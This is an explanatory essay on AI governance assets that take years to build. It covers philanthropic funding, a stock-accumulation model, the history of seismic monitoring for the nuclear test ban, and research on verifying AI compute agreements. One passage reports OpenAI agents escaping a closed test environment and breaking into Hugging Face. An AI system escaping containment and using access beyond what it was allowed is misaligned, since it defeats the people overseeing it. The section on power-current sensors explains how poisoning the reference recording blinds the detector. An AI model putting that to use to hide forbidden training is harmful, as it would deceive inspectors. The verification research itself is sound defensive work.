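# Trust, relationships and institutions in AI governance that take years to build

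## Why some governance assets take years to build

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, institutions and working habits that governments, companies and researchers use to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. With enough money, a foundation can rent offices, hire researchers and secure computing power within months. But money can't quickly buy things such as enough trust between a Chinese and an American scientist for them to speak frankly, a legislative aide who knows which expert to call, or an inspection method that engineers have already tried, broken and repaired. These take years to develop, so the work has to start well before they are needed.

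The difference matters because so much money is arriving. By one informal estimate, philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion in 2026 to AI safety nonprofits, which work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and the total has been growing about 60% a year. The estimate may be high because it includes $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts Coefficient's giving for all causes at $2 billion in 2026, with about half going to global health charities, which would leave only about $1 billion for everything else.

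Much more money may follow. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at about $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and the Associated Press reported a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, which would put the pledges well over $100 billion. Nobody can force the donors to follow through, and much of the money will go to other causes. Still, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. The Counterfactual, a publication on the use of this money, has argued that enlarging existing fellowships and research groups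 will not be enough.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI called in outside analysts. TNW reported that the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient had granted $36.6 million the previous November, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A donor could easily have paid six days of salaries in July, but could not have produced analysts that week who knew the subject and whom OpenAI was willing to let in.

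### Six terms

A *governance asset* is anything lasting that helps people govern AI well, such as a relationship, a reputation, a tested method or an experienced office. A family doctor who has known a patient for twenty years is a similar asset to a household. AI has *salience* when voters, legislators and heads of government treat it as a major issue, much as roofs become a major issue in a storm, when roofers are busy.

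*Lead time* is the calendar time between starting to build an asset and being able to use it. For an apple tree, it is the years from planting to the first crop. *Serial time* is the part of the lead time that extra money and people cannot shorten, because one step must follow another. For example, dough has to rise before it is baked, and a second baker does not make it rise faster.

*Depreciation* is the rate at which an asset loses value when nobody maintains it. School French, for example, fades over ten years without conversation. *Upkeep* is the yearly cost of preventing that loss, such as the price of a boiler's annual service.

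### The stock equation

One line of arithmetic connects the terms:

K(t+1) = (1 − d)K(t) + g(spending)

K(t) is the size of the asset in year t, d is the fraction lost each year, and g(spending) is the amount of new asset that a year's spending creates. If d is 0.2 and nobody spends anything, about a third of the asset remains after five years. Upkeep is the spending needed to replace each year's loss, so that g(spending) equals dK.

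The idea comes from business strategy. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) compared a firm's know-how to water in a bathtub, with research spending as the tap and obsolescence as a leak. A manager can change the spending at once, but the stock of know-how takes time to change. The strategy scholar Jay Barney had theorized that firms acquire their strategic resources on markets. Dierickx and Cool replied that some resources are never traded. Customers' trust, for example, comes from a history of honest dealing, and they cited the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that anyone who has to buy trust already has doubts about the purchase. Barney's rejoinder, printed with the article, was that slow accumulation also has a cost, which a firm can weigh against the value of the result. Likewise, a governance asset that has no market price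 can still be a bad investment.

Some assets take years to build because the same effort produces less when it is squeezed into a shorter time. Dierickx and Cool called this effect "time compression diseconomies" and illustrated it with an English lord whose recipe for a perfect lawn is good soil, seed, water and mowing, kept up for five centuries. The effect is an instance of diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input. Students who do a two-year business degree in one year learn less, even with twice the teaching, and a crash research programme typically yields less know-how than the same budget spread over a longer period.

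Invented numbers can illustrate the penalty. Let g, the units added each year, be the square root of that year's spending in millions of dollars, and let d, the annual depreciation rate, be 0.1. A funder who spends $4 million a year for four years adds 2 units each year and ends with 6.9 units after depreciation. A funder who spends the same $16 million in one year gets 4 units. Reaching 6.9 units in one year would take about $47 million.

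Diminishing returns make it expensive to build quickly, but serial time limits the speed at any budget. If nobody could add more than 2 units a year at any price, 6.9 units would take four years, and a donor with $47 billion would wait as long as a donor with $16 million. On the same invented curve, holding 6.9 units steady costs less than half a million dollars a year. Because g flattens, small, regular payments buy more per dollar than large, rushed ones, so letting an asset lapse and rebuilding it in a hurry costs more than maintaining it.

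In theory, developing a resource faster carries a penalty, but the field evidence is mixed. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives the penalty from diminishing returns to effort. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) uses a simulation to trace it to productivity, the length of the production cycle and limits on what an organisation can absorb. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates, with a larger penalty where clinics mainly treated complex cases. But *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examined 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and found the penalty in only 12% of them. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved a firm $6.3 million.

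The two results may be compatible. An oil project consists largely of equipment and labour that a firm can buy, and delay has its own costs, while a clinic improves by learning from one patient before treating the next. If this explanation is right, the penalty for rushing should be heaviest for assets that consist of learning or trust. This is a conjecture, and Dierickx and Cool warned that many kinds of accumulation show no such penalty, so each governance asset needs its own evidence.

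The equation also leaves out three effects. Firms with a large stock of know-how often add to it more easily, so g can rise with K and a newcomer starts slowly. One stock can depend on another. For example, a firm without a service network hears fewer of the customer suggestions that lead to new products. And sometimes nobody, including the owner, can say exactly which actions built the asset, so a latecomer doesn't know exactly what to copy.

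Accepting money can even damage a reputation. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has declined donations to protect its actual and perceived impartiality. Other groups that accept gifts from Anthropic's staff risk looking like an arm of the company they assess. If AI share prices fall, budgets for independent scrutiny fall too, while the governance assets those budgets maintain continue to depreciate.

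### When work is worth most

The equation describes how an asset grows, but not when to start building it. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed timing in a 2014 essay on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it.

One reason to wait is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to address it. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

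But Ord also gave four reasons to act sooner. Course setting, or checking that the whole effort is aimed the right way, is more useful early because less work is wasted. Self-improvement, such as education or better organisation, is more useful early because there are more years to benefit from it. Growth multiplies later effort. Invested money might double in two or three decades, and Ord guessed that an early hour spent recruiting others could yield a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. The last reason is serial depth, his name for what serial time measures. Builders cannot start a skyscraper's tenth storey before the ninth, and the steps in a long chain of research must also be done in order.

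Of these, Ord was least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. Whether that guess is right matters a great deal for AI governance, because a two-year chain of steps would only be an inconvenience, while a ten-year chain would have to be started before the need is obvious.

Ord counted political influence among the things worth gaining early. Like money, it is flexible because people can apply it to whatever the final steps turn out to be, so it loses little value from nearsightedness. But he counted only lasting gains with a small upkeep as self-improvement. Influence that rests on a few officials may fail this test when they leave, and in terms of the equation, his advice holds only if d is low. Some governance assets are also inflexible. A method for checking one kind of computer chip, for example, is vulnerable to the nearsightedness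 he described.

Ord also expected the field to have more time before AI became a political issue. He used a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and concluded that most of the risk lay at least 25 years away. In a later note, he gave a reason to still do some direct work early, which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra hour of work will count for more. In 2026, a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay is cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project, asked readers whether the field should have spent more of the intervening years building up funding, power and general expertise. One reader answered that the field still didn't have enough of the talent and power that big problems require.

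### When AI became salient

Whether a governance asset takes too long to build depends on the deadline, and the deadline depends on whose attention the asset requires. American legislators were paying attention to AI by May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That autumn, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AI became a campaign issue for most candidates only later. Gizmodo reported a *Washington Post* count from the 2026 campaign in which 40% of races had candidates who listed AI and data centers as issues on their websites.

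The public was the last group to take AI seriously as an issue, and has done so only partly. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to Americans, though no other issue had risen as much in a year. When Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June for the single biggest issue facing the country, 1% chose AI. On a broader question in October, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, against 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). On election day, voters' top issues were the economy and the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

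Many Americans worry about AI, but it is not yet a high political priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults hold that view and that about eight in ten think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of helping China. AI could become a priority suddenly. In a discussion hosted by The Argument, a magazine that polls voters on AI, one participant worried that it would take a crisis to raise the issue's salience. Crises come without warning, so an asset that takes five years to build will not be ready if work on it starts when the crisis does.

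### Four questions for each case

We can use four questions to compare governance assets as different as seismometers that detect nuclear tests and a congressional aide's good opinion of an expert.

- How long did it take? The count runs in calendar years from the first serious work to the first real use, and it separates serial time from years lost because nobody would pay.
- What shortened the time? Money sometimes does. So might a crisis, or an older institution whose staff and reputation the builders could borrow.
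- How fast did it decay? The answer gives a rough value for d, and with it the upkeep that somebody would have had to pay.
- What could replace it? Dierickx and Cool described how the copier maker Canon designed machines that needed little servicing, which made part of Xerox's large service network obsolete. A substitute of that kind could spare a latecomer the wait, and could leave an early builder with an asset that nobody needs.

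## Seismic monitoring for the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

Seismologists spent almost four decades preparing to verify a ban on nuclear tests that governments had not yet agreed to, much as people proposing ways to verify AI agreements are doing now. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. By then scientists had rehearsed a large part of its monitoring system. The record is long enough to roughly estimate serial time, although politics caused much of the delay.

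### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere alarmed the public in the 1950s, and governments began to discuss a ban. On 1 July 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out whether violations could be detected. They agreed that sound, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal a test in the air, and that sound waves in the water would reveal one at sea. Underground tests were harder to identify because debris from a deep enough explosion never reaches the surface. Distant observers can detect only the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause many times a day.

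According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the experts had data from only one underground test, a 1957 explosion in Nevada with the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons). They accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes, which was to check whether the first seismic wave to arrive moved the ground up or down. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. But background noise can hide the first movement of a small event, and at most stations a cheating government could have reversed the reading by switching a few wires.

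The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. The head of the British delegation suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he thought could identify 90% of events down to five kilotons. After seven weeks the conference agreed to recommend a system based on his plan, but nobody ever built it.

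New American tests that October suggested the system would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Experiments with chemical explosives later confirmed the effect but found a smaller reduction. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that did not ban underground testing.

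Some of the early confusion came from converting a seismic magnitude, m, into a yield, Y, in kilotons. Seismologists use a formula of this form:

m = A + B log Y

The constants A and B depend on the rock. Romney apparently used 3.9 and 2/3 in 1959, which makes a magnitude of 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. Seismologists later found values of 3.92 and 0.81 for the Nevada site, which give about 10 kilotons for the same magnitude, and 4.45 and 0.75 for part of the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, which give only 2.5. The yields differ because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic energy. To be sure of the Soviet constants, American scientists needed Soviet explosions of known yield, which they could not buy.

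Money did speed up other work. Before 1960, basic seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. By 1970, the US government had spent about $450 million on Vela Uniform, its research programme on detecting underground tests, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute that the programme helped to create. Vela Uniform also paid for a standard network of 125 stations in more than 60 countries. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. But governments took another quarter of a century to agree on a comprehensive treaty.

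### A standing group

Until 1973, seismologists met occasionally in Geneva. After the last of these meetings, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that one-off meetings would lead nowhere and that the same experts should work together continuously under a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976, at Sweden's proposal, the body now called the Conference on Disarmament created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from East, West and non-aligned countries. Their task was to design an international system for detecting seismic events, while diplomats remained responsible for negotiating a treaty. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is a history by an Italian seismologist who attended the 1973 meeting and later joined the group.

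The group had unusually stable leadership. Dahlman chaired it from 1983 until it ended in 1996, and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was its scientific secretary for all twenty years.

Its first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations that would send data to international centres over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system. For every signal, each station would send a few measurements, such as arrival time and strength, which the group called Level I data. It would send the full recording, or Level II data, only on request. In early trials, analysts read the measurements off the seismograms by eye and sent them by telex. According to Ringdal and his co-authors, this design became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. The group produced the plan in under two years and spent most of the next seventeen finding out how to make it work.

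### Three worldwide tests

| Test | Dates | Participants | Data centres | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | October to December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| GSETT-2 | April to June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra | Late bulletins, uneven coverage, conflicting results |
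| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end | Arlington | Fewer primary stations than planned |

GSETT stands for Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test. In GSETT-1, countries exchanged only short Level I readings. In 1987, the group agreed to add full recordings. It took four years to set up the equipment and run short trials before the main phase of GSETT-2, which covered 42 consecutive days of data.

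GSETT-2's failures were the most useful. According to the group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), final bulletins generally came out a day or two after the seven-day target, and in a few cases at least fifteen days after it. About a fifth of the signal readings missed their deadline, and more than half of the readings could not be matched to any event. Around half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America thinly. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four data centres. The group concluded that a treaty should have a single centre. It had not yet addressed how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, the question the experts had faced in 1958.

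For GSETT-3, the group needed better software to work out which signals from dozens of stations came from the same event. Older programs started from a trial location and searched for combinations of signals that fitted it. In 1989, Ringdal and Tormod Kværna developed a method that lays a grid over a region or the whole globe. For each grid point and moment, the computer adds up the signals that match the arrival times expected from an event there, and treats a high total as an event. An American contractor built the worldwide version.

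The United States paid for the GSETT-3 data centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. The group's 1994 plan called for 58 primary stations, which send data continuously, but only 43 were contributing when the centre closed in 2000. The United States then gave the software to the treaty's new organisation in Vienna.

### Stations near the test sites

Until the mid-1980s, the Soviet delegation wanted to move in small steps, and the exchange of full recordings was contentious. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. An earlier attempt by the two governments to do something similar had failed. The United States proposed a station at Obninsk in Russia in 1979, and the Soviets accepted a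 few months later, but by then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan and Washington would not export the equipment.

In July 1986, the Soviet ambassador in Geneva endorsed the exchange of full recordings. Ringdal and his colleagues attribute the new attitude to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before. The stations may have helped, but the same political change probably explains both the stations and the endorsement. The stations had a clearer effect on other scientists. A consortium of American universities saw that the Soviets would now allow foreign instruments, and in 1988 it began a joint programme with the Academy that planned for about 20 stations. The White House had rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government-run stations.

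The two governments were also arguing about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. From 1981, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the accusations rested on a poor correction for the difference between Nevada's rock and Kazakhstan's. An Air Force review panel had chosen a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The treaty's protocol required both sides to exchange calibration data, but only once they had ratified the treaty. They exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

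That summer, the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. NORSAR's reading of the Soviet explosion was consistent with the limit. The dispute faded, and the US Senate approved the threshold treaty in 1990.

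Calibration was one way to make seismic estimates more accurate, and combining different kinds of seismic wave was another. If one method is accurate to within a factor K, then Z independent methods of the same quality are together accurate to within a factor F:

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

If a method of estimating yield has an uncertainty factor of 2, 95% of its estimates for a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three such methods, each using a different kind of seismic wave, reduces the factor to about 1.5 and narrows the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons. Stations inside the Soviet Union made it easier to record all three kinds of wave.

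CORRTEX could not detect a secret test, because somebody has to install its cable in advance. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and Gregory van der Vink for the university consortium, so both had an interest in arguing that politics was the real obstacle. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods.

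### How much of the time was serial

The Group of Scientific Experts existed for twenty years, so the steps in its part of the work that had to happen in sequence took at most that long. Some steps did have to follow one another. NORSAR's small array, a cluster of linked seismometers that can locate nearby events by itself, began as an experiment with six sensors. The scientists moved to 12 in October 1980 and tried a nearly complete layout in 1983, before the permanent array of 25 opened in June 1985. Waiting also helped, because the method at first needed considerable computer power, and about five years later a minicomputer could run it in real time. Copying the array was much faster. NORSAR surveyed a site in northern Norway in 1986 and built a second array there in 1987.

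The data-exchange system was developed in its own series of steps. The first design took under two years, GSETT-2 took four years from decision to full operation, and nearly three more years passed between the group's evaluation of that test and the start of GSETT-3. With a year or two allowed for GSETT-1, the total is roughly ten years. This is an estimate from the dates, and a better-funded group might have been quicker, since some countries could afford to contribute only limited data. But it is much longer than the couple of years Ord guessed for serial depth in business.

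The other ten years or so were mostly spent waiting. Soviet caution and the Reagan administration's opposition to further limits on testing contributed to the seven-year gap between the first two tests. Calibration is the clearest example, since it took one summer of measurements and twelve years of politics.

It is harder to tell how much of the time was needed to build trust and how much was only waiting, because trust may have grown during the idle years. Soviet experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva for many years when several visited NORSAR in May 1987. Ringdal and his colleagues recall that by the time of GSETT-3, members trusted one another enough to settle most questions about the test easily. No one tested whether five years of meetings would have been enough to build that trust.

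### Did the groundwork make the treaty possible?

The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments lacked the will for one, and with showing that seismic verification was feasible. The speed of the talks seems to support this. They began in January 1994 and the chairman presented his final text in August 1996, whereas the same conference had taken from 1980 to 1992 to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

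The earlier seismic work clearly saved time. Negotiators took most of the 50 primary seismic stations from those already in GSETT-3 and could transfer its data centre to the new organisation almost directly. Scientists who knew each other could also break a deadlock. In late 1995, China asked for an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, and Russia objected. The Norwegian delegation offered a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could pick up sound waves from the sea, and both sides accepted.

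But the history of the treaty's three other monitoring networks weakens the claim. These networks detect radioactive particles and gases, low-frequency sound in the air, and sound in the oceans. Scientists had shared little knowledge about any of them internationally when a group of experts began work on the networks in late 1994. A year later, the group had essentially agreed on them, with 80, 60 and 11 stations respectively. If a year was enough for those, negotiators could perhaps have written a seismic network into the treaty without twenty years of preparation.

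Three things count against that conclusion. First, experts had considered underground tests the hardest to detect since 1958, so the seismic network needed the most proof that it would work. Second, the designers of the other networks could use the seismic one as a model. Third, the networks still had to be built after countries agreed on them. In Norway, the organisation certified the two existing seismic arrays in 2000 and 2001. It did not certify the new low-frequency sound station until 2013, after about ten years of failed negotiations over a fence at the original site. Negotiators also left out satellites, partly because of the cost, and other methods that too few countries understood.

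Politics explains the treaty's timing better than technology does. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United States stopped in 1992, and the Cold War was over. Ten years of preparation starting in 1992 would have ended in 2002, after the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. The groundwork probably did not cause the treaty, but it let negotiators use a short political opening without first arguing about whether anyone could detect an underground explosion.

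Even so, verification was one of the Senate's objections to the treaty in 1999. Pierce Corden noted in 2013 that effective verification had, over the years, come to mean detecting ever smaller explosions. Because the standard kept rising, better instruments could not settle the argument.

The treaty has not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and in 2021 eight of them, including the United States and China, had not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. By 2021, the organisation had certified 303 of 337 planned facilities, and the network had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. On-site inspections, however, cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

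The system also needs upkeep. The Vienna organisation's budget was close to $130 million in 2021, and because the treaty leaves member states to judge suspicious events, each state that wants to do so needs its own experts. NORSAR's funding from the Norwegian foreign ministry fell for years and only recently returned to its 1999 level, adjusted for inflation, which allowed the institute to hire a new generation of staff. Funding could not preserve NORSAR's link to Apatity in north-western Russia, where it had built an array with a Russian institute in 1992. The array sent data to Norway for 28 years, until new Russian rules ended the transmission in September 2020.

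## Research on verifying AI agreements

Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a data centre training a forbidden AI model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Anyone checking an AI agreement would need to find out what the computers inside are doing, preferably without learning the owner's secrets.

Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, dates research on verifying AI agreements to 2020 in its 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to work out what a complete verification system would need. Baker and Kulp work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

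### What inspectors would have to check

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for months. Companies develop their most capable models at this scale, and the limit leaves small laboratories and home computers alone. Owners of large clusters would confidentially declare what hardware they have and what they did with it. An inspector, who might work for a rival government or an international agency, would then check four things:

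- The declared work happened as described. A company might claim to have trained a model on one set of data when it used another.
- The declared work follows the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a model that skipped a required safety test.
- The declared cluster did nothing else, such as training a secret model between other jobs.
- The country has no undeclared clusters, for example in an underground hall.

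Baker and colleagues focus on chips because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. A cheat has to beat only one of the four checks, and would choose the weakest. If several independent methods serve the same check, and method i catches a violation with probability pᵢ, together they catch it with probability P:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Three methods that each independently catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. But if only one of them can find hidden clusters, a government that builds a hidden cluster still has a 50% chance of avoiding detection. Baker and colleagues therefore looked for groups of similar methods where each group could cover all four checks. They found six, which they call layers.

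*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to restrict algorithms and data as well as computing, because progress in one can offset limits on another. Even perfect checks on computing would therefore not be enough to verify such a halt.

### The six layers

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of the code and data that produced each model. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep hidden from each other. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has piloted versions of Confidential Computing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

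Today's chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a government that wants to cheat. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates a lead time of two to five years for more secure chips, including the time for them to replace most of the chips in use.

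Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Inspectors compare the copy with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Technicians can fit taps to existing equipment, and engineers can design them for security without worrying about speed. But to capture all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign the fastest links between chips, which are proprietary and sometimes share a package with the chip. Taps further away capture less, and they reveal little if the owner encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. Researchers still need software that can tell from the recorded traffic whether a cluster did only the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated one to three years for a related device, a secure processor that engineers add to existing chips inside a tamper-proof case.

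Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw. If chips use more power than the declared work needs, or the work takes suspiciously long, the owner may be running something else. Sensors cannot show that the declared work happened, so inspectors would also rerun random parts of it on computers they trust. Researchers still need good estimates of how much power each kind of work should take, and ways to spot data designed to fool the rerun. Small violations could go undetected within the margin of error. Scher and Thiergart thought one version, which compares a chip's activity with recordings of approved work, was highly feasible within two years, though mass-producing the equipment could take months or years more.

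Whistleblower programmes rely on it being hard to keep many people quiet. A company would confidentially show its employees some of what it had declared, so that they could recognise a lie. Employees would also regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could help. A programme could start soon because it needs no new technology, but it could fail if a violator involved only a few loyal people. Big models have needed many more, with OpenAI listing 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listing 1,254 to its Gemini models. Those numbers could fall as AI does more of the engineering.

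Inspectors could also interview staff who do not want to reveal anything, and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Inspectors would keep to agreed topics to protect trade secrets. Interviews could start as early as whistleblower programmes could, but their value depends on how well people lie. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

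National intelligence agencies already use informants, intercepted communications and hacking, none of which requires the other side's consent. They have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to violations. But other countries would find it hard to check a claim that rests on secret sources, and nobody can say how much the agencies would miss.

### Prototypes and pilots in 2026

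Researchers have made the most progress in testing sensors. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson clamped a coil around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, answered requests or trained a small model. Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise training from examples, and one team reached 97% accuracy. But detection fell to between 48% and 88% against a disguise the software had not seen, until the team added a second test.

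Kimpson instead trained the software to recognize the declared work and flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training hidden in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

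The weak point was the reference recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the level that 5% of the recorded stretches of permitted work would exceed. Once training made up 5% of the recording, the threshold rose high enough to let some training through. Adding 18 stretches of training (a minute and a half in total) to 340 stretches of permitted work cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The inspector would not notice, because the software raised no false alarms and still caught training that nobody had tried to hide. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson tested only one chip and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

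Scher and Thiergart proposed this kind of check in November 2024, and Kimpson found no previous experiment on it that used sensors outside the chip. The first test on a single chip therefore came about two years after the proposal, though Scher and Thiergart had thought the whole method could be feasible sooner than that. Their estimate probably assumed a more serious effort than the field has made.

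Two companies are working with larger systems. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200 chips, with network taps and a method for rerunning declared work. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting equipment to racks of the older H100 chips. A government-funded red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

Other systems have been proposed but not yet built. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes one that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. Each side would rerun the declared work on computers it trusts, and the two would compare results, which might avoid the need for a single data centre that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that records a cluster's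 traffic, but does not try to solve the problem of undeclared computers.

Baker and colleagues could identify little funding. Donors gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure add-on processors and expected to give $2 million to $10 million more in 2025 for hardware mechanisms, not all for verification. Vela Uniform, the American programme to detect nuclear tests, had cost more than thirty times as much by 1970. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, called for the government's centre for AI testing to set up a verification consortium with industry, which would build test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also called for research programmes at two federal science agencies.

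Export controls might create a use for verification methods sooner than a treaty would. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing the methods first on chips that American companies sell abroad. For example, an official could estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to trusted servers.

### What needs serial time

Scher and Thiergart asked which methods governments could introduce quickly if they had the political will, and which need early work. They listed those that need early work in an appendix called "Mechanisms Needed Early".

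| What must start early | Estimated lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Designing and testing a processor and tamper-proof case that both sides trust |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | Designing the chips, then replacing those in use |
| Chips that run models but cannot practically train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Blocking training methods that nobody has invented yet |
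| A data centre that both sides trust | No figure, possibly years | Ruling out hidden flaws from many suppliers |
| Tracking of existing chips and the chip supply chain | No figure | Finding chips already sold and preventing secret production |
| Security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model | Possibly many years | Keeping out the most capable governments |

Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also expected that physical inspection could often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay in place.

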